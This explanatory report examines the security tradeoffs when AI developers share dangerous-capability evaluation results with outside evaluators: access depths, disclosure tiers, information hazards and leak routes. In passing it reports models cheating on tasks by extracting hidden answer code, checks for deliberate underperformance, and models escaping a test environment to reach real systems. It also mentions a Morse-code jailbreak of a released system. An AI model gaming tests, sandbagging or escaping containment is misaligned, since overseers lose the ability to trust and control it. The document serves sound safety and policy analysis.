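# Information security tradeoffs in sharing frontier AI evaluation results with outside parties

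## What do developers share with outside evaluators?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before releasing one, its developer usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that the tester typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs.

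Developers increasingly use third-party evaluators, which are separate organisations that test a model or check the developer's safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says these evaluators can confirm the developer's claims, bring independent methods and supply extra expertise. To do any of this, they need information that is not public. That information can then leak, by accident or on purpose, to someone not authorised to have it.

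An outsider may have access to a model, knowledge of findings about it, or permission to publish those findings, and can have one without the others. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI sought an outside check on the worst that someone could do with its openly released model gpt-oss. OpenAI sent outsiders records of test runs and details of its method rather than asking them to repeat its experiments. The outsiders, who needed knowledge of the findings far more than they needed the model, returned recommendations.

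NPR reports an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, especially in software and AI research. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have provided access and model usage. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Apollo's methods draw on research into models' internal workings. Irregular runs capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a target computer system.

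The UK government has its own evaluator, the AI Security Institute. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published before it changed its name in February 2025, lists its subjects as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. Embedded evaluators, a newer kind, work inside the developer with access to some internal systems and employees. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the first such partnership in September 2026.

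What an evaluator needs depends on what it is testing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes evaluations of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on human performance. An evaluator measuring what the underlying model can do wants a version that does not refuse, while one testing the safeguards wants them switched on and preferably some knowledge of how they work.

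### What moves, and in which direction

Most of the sensitive material moves from developer to evaluator. For the GPT-5 tests, OpenAI provided early versions of the model, selected internal results and models with fewer safeguards. Several evaluators could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The AI Security Institute asks to be able to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples. It also wants regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, in which they share internal results it can use to calibrate its own.

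Evaluators send their findings back to developers, sometimes with transcripts, the full records of test runs. They also need to protect their test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model on them, and the score would lose most of its meaning. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, therefore reports summary statistics so that developers cannot identify individual tasks, and it withholds one set of tasks from all outside parties. The AI Security Institute seeks guarantees that developers will not log its tests. When it wrote about this, it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might involve national security.

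Either side may then pass material on to the public, governments or rival developers. The usual public document is the system card, a report issued with a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. All three were weak on examples of test material and on the conditions testers used to elicit the model's abilities. Some of those gaps may be deliberate, since a sample question about a pathogen can be an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. But readers cannot tell whether a developer withheld a detail out of caution or left it out by mistake.

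### How deep the access goes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access into three depths.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, but not see any of the model's internals. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals. The evaluator might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, or some of the intermediate values it computes (its activations), and can fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the activations, use gradients (which show how a small change in one internal number would affect the result) and set the objective for fine-tuning. Even then, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model)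 can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through a controlled interface, an arrangement researchers call structured access.

Deeper access improves evaluators' measurements but also exposes more about the model. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can estimate performance directly instead of sampling answers repeatedly, and tests that alter a model's internals have uncovered behaviour that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone could also use the output probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture.

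The three depths describe how far an evaluator can see into a model, but they don't measure how much damage the access could do. Access to a helpful-only model, which answers harmful requests because it has no trained refusals, counts as black-box in this scheme. Someone planning a cyberattack would probably find a login to that model more useful than a table of probabilities.

The paper then pairs depth of access with amount of information to make three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

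| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: prompts and outputs, chain of thought, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, output probabilities, filter responses | White-box: full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to filters |
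| Internal evaluation results | Statements about internal test runs | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts, analyses of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguard details | List of measures, filter design, performance figures | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, adversarial prompt sets, rules on employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing further | More than 20 business days |

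Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when the decision to deploy depends on the result. They map the levels onto three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The mapping is their own interpretation, and they say the code allows others.

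The paper labels AL1 "minimal information", but AL1 includes more than that suggests. The paper ranks the design of the filters and their measured performance in its middle tier of information, yet AL1 includes both because the code calls for outside evaluators to assess whether safeguards work.

The access developers give outside evaluators does not match any single level. According to NPR, SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, a fifth of the AL1 minimum. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the UK institute and its US counterpart safeguards material at the AL2 level or beyond, including several versions of their filters and documented weaknesses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

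### How much a developer reveals of its own results

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail at which a developer can describe its internal tests to an evaluator.

The lowest level consists of assertions, such as yes-or-no statements. OpenAI's dealings with METR over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, are a nearly pure example. OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. These are developer assurances, meaning statements about evidence the evaluator has not seen. METR had not verified them and assumed for its assessment that they were true. METR did receive confidential information about the assumptions behind its forecast of future progress, so the sharing was not limited to assertions.

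At the middle level, the developer describes its methods and gives sample sizes, confidence intervals and how much of the relevant area its tests cover. These figures can change how an evaluator interprets a result. Suppose a developer reports that its model never completed a dangerous task. If the model made 20 independent attempts, a true success rate as high as 14% is compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. With 200 attempts, the upper limit falls to about 1.5%. An evaluator needs to know the number of attempts to distinguish these cases.

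At the highest level of sharing, developers provide full internal reports, with methods, thresholds and results, along with transcripts from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. An evaluator can use these to judge whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model or weak testing. They also show whether the developer tested the model only with its safeguards on, which would make it look safer than it would be once someone found a way round them. But the transcripts may contain details of specific pathogens or a working method for defeating a safeguard.

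### One evaluation, from contract to published summary

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations in June 2026. METR's evaluation of the model shows how shared material spreads. The account below follows METR (2026), with details from other evaluations to fill in missing steps.

1. METR signs a standard non-disclosure agreement. Nothing about the model has moved yet, but the contract settles the status of what comes later. In the sample terms that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and the evaluator's own work product. If METR's terms are similar, its findings are confidential from the moment it makes them.

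2. OpenAI opens the model to METR through an API, an interface that lets outside software send prompts and receive answers. METR's testers are the first new people with access. They can use the final version, read its raw chain of thought, and use a "railfree" version, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* defines as one with neither system-level filters nor learned refusals. Material also flows the other way at this point, because METR's test tasks arrive on OpenAI's servers as prompts.

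3. OpenAI sends information about the model and the company: a setup guide for Codex, its software for running the model as a coding agent, answers to a questionnaire on risk, other test scores, and accounts of incidents inside OpenAI. METR's analysts and its file storage become new holders. Someone who obtained these files would learn a good deal about OpenAI without ever touching the model.

4. METR runs its software tasks, and transcripts accumulate on its systems. Some record the model cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A further system may read them too. In the GPT-5 evaluation, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI reviewer went through the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance.

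5. METR's draft goes to OpenAI, where the communications and legal teams have to approve it. They may be seeing the findings for the first time. Results can also go back earlier: a comment by Sato, of METR, mentions an interim report that OpenAI received during the GPT-5 evaluation.

6. METR publishes its summary, and rivals and would-be attackers can read it along with everyone else. It puts the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and beyond 270 hours if it counts as success. METR regards neither figure as robust. What stays out is harder to see from outside, but for the GPT-5 report Sato lists the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context around the interim report.

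SecureBio had several versions of the same model, with OpenAI's biological filters off. It found that the version without guardrails could reliably identify a known but inconvenient way to get past a commercial screening system for DNA orders. SecureBio's public summary reports that result without describing the method, so fewer people know the method than know that it works.

Sharing more information makes findings easier to check, but it also means more people hold information that could leak. METR reports that OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but an evaluator with the underlying transcripts could check for itself. The transcripts would then be on another organisation's computers, where its staff and anyone who broke in could access them. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already feasible because existing legal and technical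 measures can probably contain the risk, while the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to receive only the minimum information necessary. These positions can be compatible, since the necessary minimum depends on the claim being tested. It is hard to check that a model lacks a dangerous ability without a version that does not refuse, or that the developer's own testing was thorough without the records of that testing.

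## What could someone do with leaked evaluation results?

The harm from a leaked evaluation depends on which part leaks and who reads it. A statement that a model might help someone make a weapon is much less useful to that person than a transcript of the model helping. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, into types that can be used to describe such differences. It does not assess how serious each harm is or whether the benefits of publishing outweigh it.

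Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter most for evaluation findings. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a transcript can contain such details. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help, and a description of a testing technique can pass one on. Sometimes just knowing that a thing can be done is enough, as with the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of methods to choose from, and an expert who points out the most potent ones shortens the search. A high score in one area can likewise draw attention to it.

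### An invented report, layer by layer

Suppose a developer has tested whether its unreleased model, Heron, could help untrained people with laboratory work that might contribute to a biological weapon. The developer has written up the results in five parts.

The report opens with the overall conclusion: the developer cannot rule out that Heron would give a novice meaningful help, so it will release the model only with its strictest safeguards. An honest reader learns how seriously the developer takes the risk, and a health agency or a company that sells DNA gets some notice. A malicious user learns that Heron may be worth trying, but gains little from this because several developers have already issued similar warnings about their own models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A ranking of Heron against other models would help an attacker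 more, by showing which one to use. A competitor learns before the release how far its rival has got, and may speed up work on its own model.

The scores let an honest reader check the claim that Heron is better than human experts. Heron answered 61% of 120 questions correctly, and the experts averaged 55%. With that many questions, the 95% confidence interval for Heron runs from about 52% to 70%, so the test would not establish the claim even if the experts' average were exact. The same score on 500 questions would give an interval of about 57% to 65%, which would be much stronger evidence. The total score gives a malicious user almost nothing to act on, but a breakdown by type of task might, because someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one would learn when to trust the model. A competitor gets a target to beat and, from the breakdown, a picture of where Heron is strong.

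The methods section explains how the testers got Heron's best performance, including the prompts, the number of attempts, any further training, and the scaffolding (software around a model that helps it plan and use tools). Honest readers need these details to tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or weak testing, but a malicious user could apply the same steps to whatever model they have. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates methods for testing dangerous capabilities from methods for eliciting more of them, and treats only the elicitation methods as potentially sensitive. The two overlap, since finding the upper limit of a model's ability requires pushing the model towards it. Competitors may gain more from this section than from any other, because some of these techniques can individually raise a model's test scores to the level of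 a significantly larger model, and a rival could use them in ordinary products.

With the test items and transcripts, a specialist can judge whether the questions are relevant to a real weapon, how hard they are, and whether the answer key is right. A malicious user might learn from the questions where experts expect an amateur to get stuck, and from Heron's best answers how to get past those points. Safeguards on the released model would not prevent this, because a version without them has already written the answers and the user can read them without access to Heron. A competitor could test its own model on the questions, or train the model on them and raise its score without making it safer or more capable.

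Finally, the report lists ways in which testers got past Heron's safeguards. An honest reader can use the list to judge whether the safeguards are as strict as promised. Charnock and colleagues say that bypass strategies and weaknesses in safety filters could help adversaries if leaked. Such a weakness may take only a sentence to describe and no skill to use. The 2025 Singapore document mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after the system's release. Until a flaw like that is fixed, anyone who reads a description of it knows how to exploit it. A competitor could check its own model for the same flaw, which would be good for everyone, or use the finding to win over Heron's customers.

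The parts of a leaked evaluation are more dangerous together than separately. Someone who knows how to get past Heron's filters gains more if the scores also show which kinds of question Heron answers well.

### Which details go to which audience

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sets out its member companies' preliminary thinking on how widely to share evaluation details. It has three tiers: public disclosure, disclosure among trusted networks, and private disclosure. The trusted networks include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers. Private disclosure is for the parties responsible for guarding against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. Under this approach, a detail should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create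 an information or attention hazard.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard based on what outside readers need to judge a developer's claims. It has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Some criteria are alternatives, for example for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. A high total means that readers have enough information to judge the tests, but it doesn't indicate whether the tests were good or the model is safe.

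Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing points if they confirm in the report that they gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and if that party supplies a statement about what it saw. The table applies both documents to the parts of the Heron report.

| Part of the report | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | Public in general terms, unless it confirms a specific new threat or a weakness someone could exploit | Public, with the supporting evidence, the results that would have changed it, and a forecast for the next three to six months |
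| Scores | Public benchmarks in full; private tests in summary; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of test runs |
| Methods for drawing out the capability | Trusted networks; hours of effort and general principles may be public | Public in detail; an outside party may vouch for sensitive parts |
| Test items | One public example without hazardous details; private datasets only for those who need them for a decision | One question and answer, redacted if necessary, with a note on whether they are typical |
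| Safeguard weaknesses | Private until the developer fixes them or a set time passes, such as 12 months | Public account of the safeguards in use and the effort made to get past them; bypass details may stay private if a third party has them |

The two documents differ most over methods. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to publish their methods, but it did not find enough agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests publishing details such as the hours spent, which show that the testers made an effort but not whether they tried the right things. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose the prompting process, the limits on time and computing, and a description of any data used for further training. They consider it much less informative to say only that "custom fine-tuning" took place.

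The Forum also lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result. Some of its experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the findings are less likely to be hazardous to share. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for one report, but if a developer publishes full details for three harmless models and only a risk level for the fourth, outsiders can guess that the fourth is dangerous. Bostrom warns that concealing information can advertise its value, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Developers could weaken this signal by withholding the same kinds of detail every time.

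The Forum also gives conflicting advice about naming a released model that has a serious flaw nobody has fixed. It tells researchers not to publish the finding that a particular model has a flaw that could significantly raise biological risk. Elsewhere it says they should name the model if it is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help.

### Does secrecy protect anyone?

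Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to test the case for secrecy. They ask how much a publication adds to what attackers already know or could find out, and whether attackers can use it. They ask the same about defenders, along with whether an effective defence exists and how hard it would be to spread. Attackers gain most when they have enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to discover it themselves.

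A conclusion like Heron's doesn't help that group much, because they would still have to get past the safeguards, ask the right questions and do the laboratory work. But withholding it could delay defenders. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published results help outsiders forecast dangerous capabilities and prepare for them, for instance with better safeguards, defensive technology or controls on supplies. This is why they ask developers to estimate when a future model might reach the next risk threshold.

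But if attackers learn little from another developer saying that it can't rule out a danger, defenders don't learn much either. A company that screens DNA orders needs to know which part of the process a new model makes easier, by how much, and how soon. Those answers come from the detailed scores and their interpretation, much of which the Forum would keep within trusted networks. So the case for publishing conclusions is strong, and the harder disagreement is about whether to publish the scores and interpretation behind them. Giving the affected companies detailed warnings in private would help, provided that someone knows which companies those are.

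The case for secrecy is stronger when someone could use the leaked text directly to cause harm, as with a complete answer to a dangerous laboratory question or a safeguard bypass that still works. It's also reasonable to worry about attention hazards, where material that seems harmless could draw attention to something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum applies this caution to its own work, promising on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that experts will review publications on AI and biological threats before release.

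Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a developer can publish a technique because a rival will soon publish it anyway. If every researcher accepted this argument, they could all justify releasing hazardous work by saying that someone else would have done so. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### The comparison with software flaws

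In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this often works because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. They add that attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers limited protection.

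AI developers borrowed this approach early. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back the original was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that AI researchers could not assume the lessons of software security would carry over.

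The comparison works fairly well for a weakness in Heron's filters. If Heron runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can protect every user immediately by changing the filter once, so the Forum's advice to keep a weakness private until someone fixes it makes sense. The fix may be less complete than a software patch, though, because a filter that blocks one wording of a request may miss another. McCaslin and colleagues also cite evidence that attackers may recover knowledge developers have tried to remove from a model.

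It works much less well for the capability itself. Heron's understanding of laboratory work is useful to legitimate scientists, and its harmful uses can't simply be deleted. The developer can restrict access or withdraw the model, but not if people have already downloaded the weights. Other developers may also build models with the same ability. The remaining defences are mostly outside the AI company, in DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines, and some take years to improve. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against.

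They also describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that no simple countermeasure was completely effective short of replacing the master-key system, which is expensive. Burglars could use the method at once, while the owners of apartment buildings and hotels had to decide whether to pay for new locks.

A fixed publication date is risky for findings of this sort because after 12 months the method will still work unless someone has changed whatever it exploits. The deadline does put pressure on a developer that would otherwise do nothing, which is one of its purposes in software. But the people who need to act on a capability may be DNA suppliers or health agencies, and a deadline puts no pressure on them if nobody has told them about the problem. Cyber evaluations are closer to the software case. If a model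 finds a flaw in a particular program, the program's maker can patch it, although the model can still find other flaws.

### Public safety, trade secrets and embarrassment

Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to attackers. Bostrom distinguishes an enemy hazard, where information strengthens someone who threatens you, from a competitiveness hazard, where it strengthens a rival who may intend no harm. An embarrassment hazard is the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out. The Heron report could pose all three, since its list of safeguard weaknesses would help an attacker, inform a rival and embarrass the developer if the press reported it.

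Both reporting schemes let developers withhold information for safety or commercial reasons. The Forum lists misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as grounds for keeping training data private. McCaslin and colleagues did not want their standard to demand details that might threaten national security or would reveal proprietary methods. A reader who finds a gap in a published report therefore can't tell which reason the developer had.

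One way to tell whether a developer is withholding a finding for public safety or for commercial reasons is to consider who would receive it. A working bypass is dangerous if the public can read it, but much less so if it goes to a government institute that keeps it secure. A trade secret may also be safe with that institute, but not with a rival. If a developer refuses to show a finding to any outside party, however secure and free of commercial interests, public safety becomes a less convincing explanation, though still a possible one, since every recipient adds some chance of a leak.

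Comparing reports from different developers also helps show which details are safe to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that each of the three reports it examined included useful details that the others lacked. If one developer can safely publish a kind of detail, such as how it graded the answers, the others probably can too. They may have left it out because they were rushed rather than to protect themselves, and a general appeal to information hazards doesn't explain the omission.

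McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Neither company could plausibly have claimed that publishing the truth would help terrorists. An AI developer sometimes can, and because the claim is sometimes true, it is harder to challenge when used as an excuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a proposal for a committee to rule on such claims. For each restriction, the committee would sign a statement of who could misuse the withheld material, how and on what scale, and other parties could object if they thought the committee insufficiently independent. The committee would struggle to write an honest statement of this kind for a finding that was merely embarrassing.

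Some of the other reasons are still legitimate. A company that pays specialists to write a private test loses much of its investment if the questions leak. Even the fear of embarrassment can have some merit. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings discouraged dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Staff at an AI company might likewise write less bluntly about a model's dangers if they expected their words to be published. That is a good reason to keep drafts and internal arguments confidential, but a weak reason to withhold the test results.

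## How does sharing raise the chance of a leak?

When a developer sends its results to an outside evaluator, keeping them secret also depends on the evaluator's staff, laptops, cloud storage and software suppliers, most of which the developer can't inspect. The added chance of a leak depends on what the evaluator holds and how carefully the evaluator protects it.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier AI developers. Google funded the project and has a stake in the subject because it decides what outsiders may see of its own models. The authors say their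 views are not necessarily Google's. The study covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and it leaves out access by government regulators.

### Routes out of an evaluation

The simplest route is accidental exposure, which involves no attacker. Hurel and colleagues describe a folder that one of Anthropic's contractors had left open to anyone. It contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. They date the news report of the exposure to July 2024, but the *Business Insider* article they cite is from 23 July 2025, which is almost certainly the right date. *Business Insider* reported no evidence that anyone had misused the contents.

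Developers make the same kind of mistake. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, *Fortune* first learned of Anthropic's Mythos model because a security lapse had left details of it in a publicly accessible database. Keeping findings in-house leaves fewer places they can leak from, but they can still leak from the developer.

An attacker can also log in with an authorized user's credentials. In August 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records. The attackers used the tokens, which work like passwords for software, to copy large volumes of data. According to Salesloft, the company behind Drift, the attackers were mainly looking for more passwords and keys.

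Anyone who has an evaluator's key to a developer's API can send prompts under the evaluator's name. If the key gives access to a version of the model without safeguards, someone who steals the key can use that version too. The password to the evaluator's file storage might be even more useful to a thief, because it would give access to the finished transcripts.

Such weaknesses can last a long time. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the latest annual breach report from Verizon, an American telecoms company. Many suppliers had cloud accounts without multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and only 23% of those suppliers had fully fixed the problem. Suppliers took close to eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. These figures cover suppliers of every kind, and AI evaluators may do better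 or worse. But an evaluation usually lasts days or weeks, so a permission error left unfixed for eight months would outlast the testing and probably the model's release.

Hurel and colleagues use the term "access persistence" for access that stays active after the agreed period and that an adversary then exploits. They file the open contractor folder under this heading, but they describe it as a misconfiguration, so it fits better under accidental exposure. A clearer example would be an evaluator's account that still worked six months after the tests had finished. Closing the account ends access to the model, but the evaluator still knows the findings. Any transcripts the evaluator has downloaded stay on its disks until someone deletes them, and the developer can't easily check that anyone has.

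Insiders can leak information by abusing the access they have been given. In 2025 the US Department of Justice charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, alleging that the employee took information about the hardware and software behind Google's data centres for training AI. An evaluator's employee could similarly copy a confidential report that they were allowed to read.

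It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a leak was an insider's doing or an accident. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not take it back. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors along with inadequate protection. That may fairly describe Meta's part, but someone with a copy probably chose to share it, because putting a file on BitTorrent usually takes a deliberate step.

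Finally, evaluators who work with several developers, as METR does, carry knowledge between them, sometimes without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose one developer shows a tester a prompting technique that makes models much better at planning laboratory work. The tester has good reason to use it on the next developer's model, because a test without it would understate what that model can do. But the second developer's engineers may then be able to read the prompts on their servers. Security software that watches for copied files would not detect this, because no file was copied.

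The RUSI study has no separate category for leaked know-how. The closest is capability reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about how a developer builds and trains a model to make a similar one. Knowing a single prompting technique is not nearly enough for that. An evaluator who had read several developers' full internal reports would know much more, and could take that knowledge to a new job.

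### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

An incident in April 2026 combined several of these routes. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave roughly 50 outside organisations access for defensive security work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). On the same day, a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model without permission.

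Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story two weeks later, and Slashdot quoted it at length under the same title. An unnamed person familiar with the group explained how it got in:

1. The person had permission to use Anthropic models and related evaluation software, through a company for which they had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models.
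2. The group guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for the locations of its other models.
3. Details of that format had come out in a recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to several leading developers.

The group avoided cybersecurity prompts and asked the model for things like simple websites, hoping Anthropic would not notice. The person said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

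The group very probably did have access, since it showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. How it got in is less certain, because that explanation depends mainly on one anonymous source. Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, and that it had detected no breach beyond that environment.

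The group gained use of a restricted model, but nobody reported that it had obtained the weights or Anthropic's test results. If the source's account is right, a login issued for one job also worked for a model that the person had no permission to use. The Next Web attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls.

Of these cases, this one is the closest to a leak by an evaluator, though it may not be very close. "Evaluating" a model can mean testing it for dangerous capabilities or rating the quality of its answers for a fee. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that hired the contractor, so outsiders can't tell which kind of work it was.

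None of these cases is a documented leak of findings by a safety evaluator. LLaMA's weights leaked, the contractor's folder exposed guidance for training, and the Mythos group gained access to a model. Containment failures are a separate matter. In the tests that Alspach (2026) recounts in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Claude models escaped their test environment and reached the real systems of three organisations, but nobody leaked a report.

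Hurel and colleagues don't give an example of leaked findings either, and they say their examples are not necessarily specific to outside evaluations. The lack of an example isn't very reassuring, because they also say that developers and others disclose few incidents involving frontier models. A leak is also easy to miss, because a thief who copies a report leaves the original in place and has no need to contact the developer's servers again.

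### How RUSI's experts rated the risks

The study's main product is a matrix that rates types of access against types of risk. Some of the risks are the routes described above. Others are things an adversary might achieve: stealing the model, reconstructing its capabilities, manipulating it so that it misbehaves for later users, or bypassing its safeguards. The study treats weaponisation, the use of a model's capabilities to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks.

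A high rating means that the type of access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means that its contribution is indirect or limited. The table shows four of the matrix's eight types of access.

| Risk | Evaluation data and results | Prompting the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
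|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Safety bypass | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Low | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Weaponisation | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Model theft | Not applicable | Medium | High | Medium |
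| Access persistence | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Evaluation data and results are rated high only for accidental exposure. They are rated medium for capability reconstruction because results show what a model can do and which way its developer is heading, and medium for safety bypass because results can reveal known weaknesses and defences. They are rated low for weaponisation, where the concern is that an attacker could use a developer's analysis of threats to choose targets.

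The ratings for prompting the model are almost the opposite, low for accidental exposure and high for safety bypass. An evaluator who can only prompt the model can attack its safeguards but starts with few confidential files to lose, while one who can only read the findings has files to lose but no model to attack. A developer's choice of what to share therefore affects the kind of risk it takes as well as the amount.

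The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and reported incidents, not measured frequencies, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. As the study defines it, the high rating for accidental exposure means that holding the findings is a primary mechanism for exposing them, not that evaluators often expose them. This is almost true by definition, since an evaluator can't accidentally publish findings it has never had.

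The authors also conclude that evaluation data and results, along with prompting, carry the lowest overall risk of any type of access. They don't give a rule for combining the ratings, and another row, for access to a model's configuration, contains no high ratings. The conclusion is plausible for summaries and scores but harder to accept for the most detailed findings. The evaluation row covers access levels AL1 and AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place full internal reports and transcripts at AL3. A low rating for weaponisation doesn't seem to fit transcripts like those in the Heron report.

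### What happens as the number of recipients grows

The chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has the same chance, p, of leaking the material in a given year, independently of the others. Each then has a 1 − p chance of not leaking, so the chance that none of n recipients leaks is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 2%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of a leak in a given year is 2% with one recipient, 9.6% with five and 18.3% with ten. The last two figures are slightly below 10% and 20% because the formula counts a year only once even if more than one recipient leaks.

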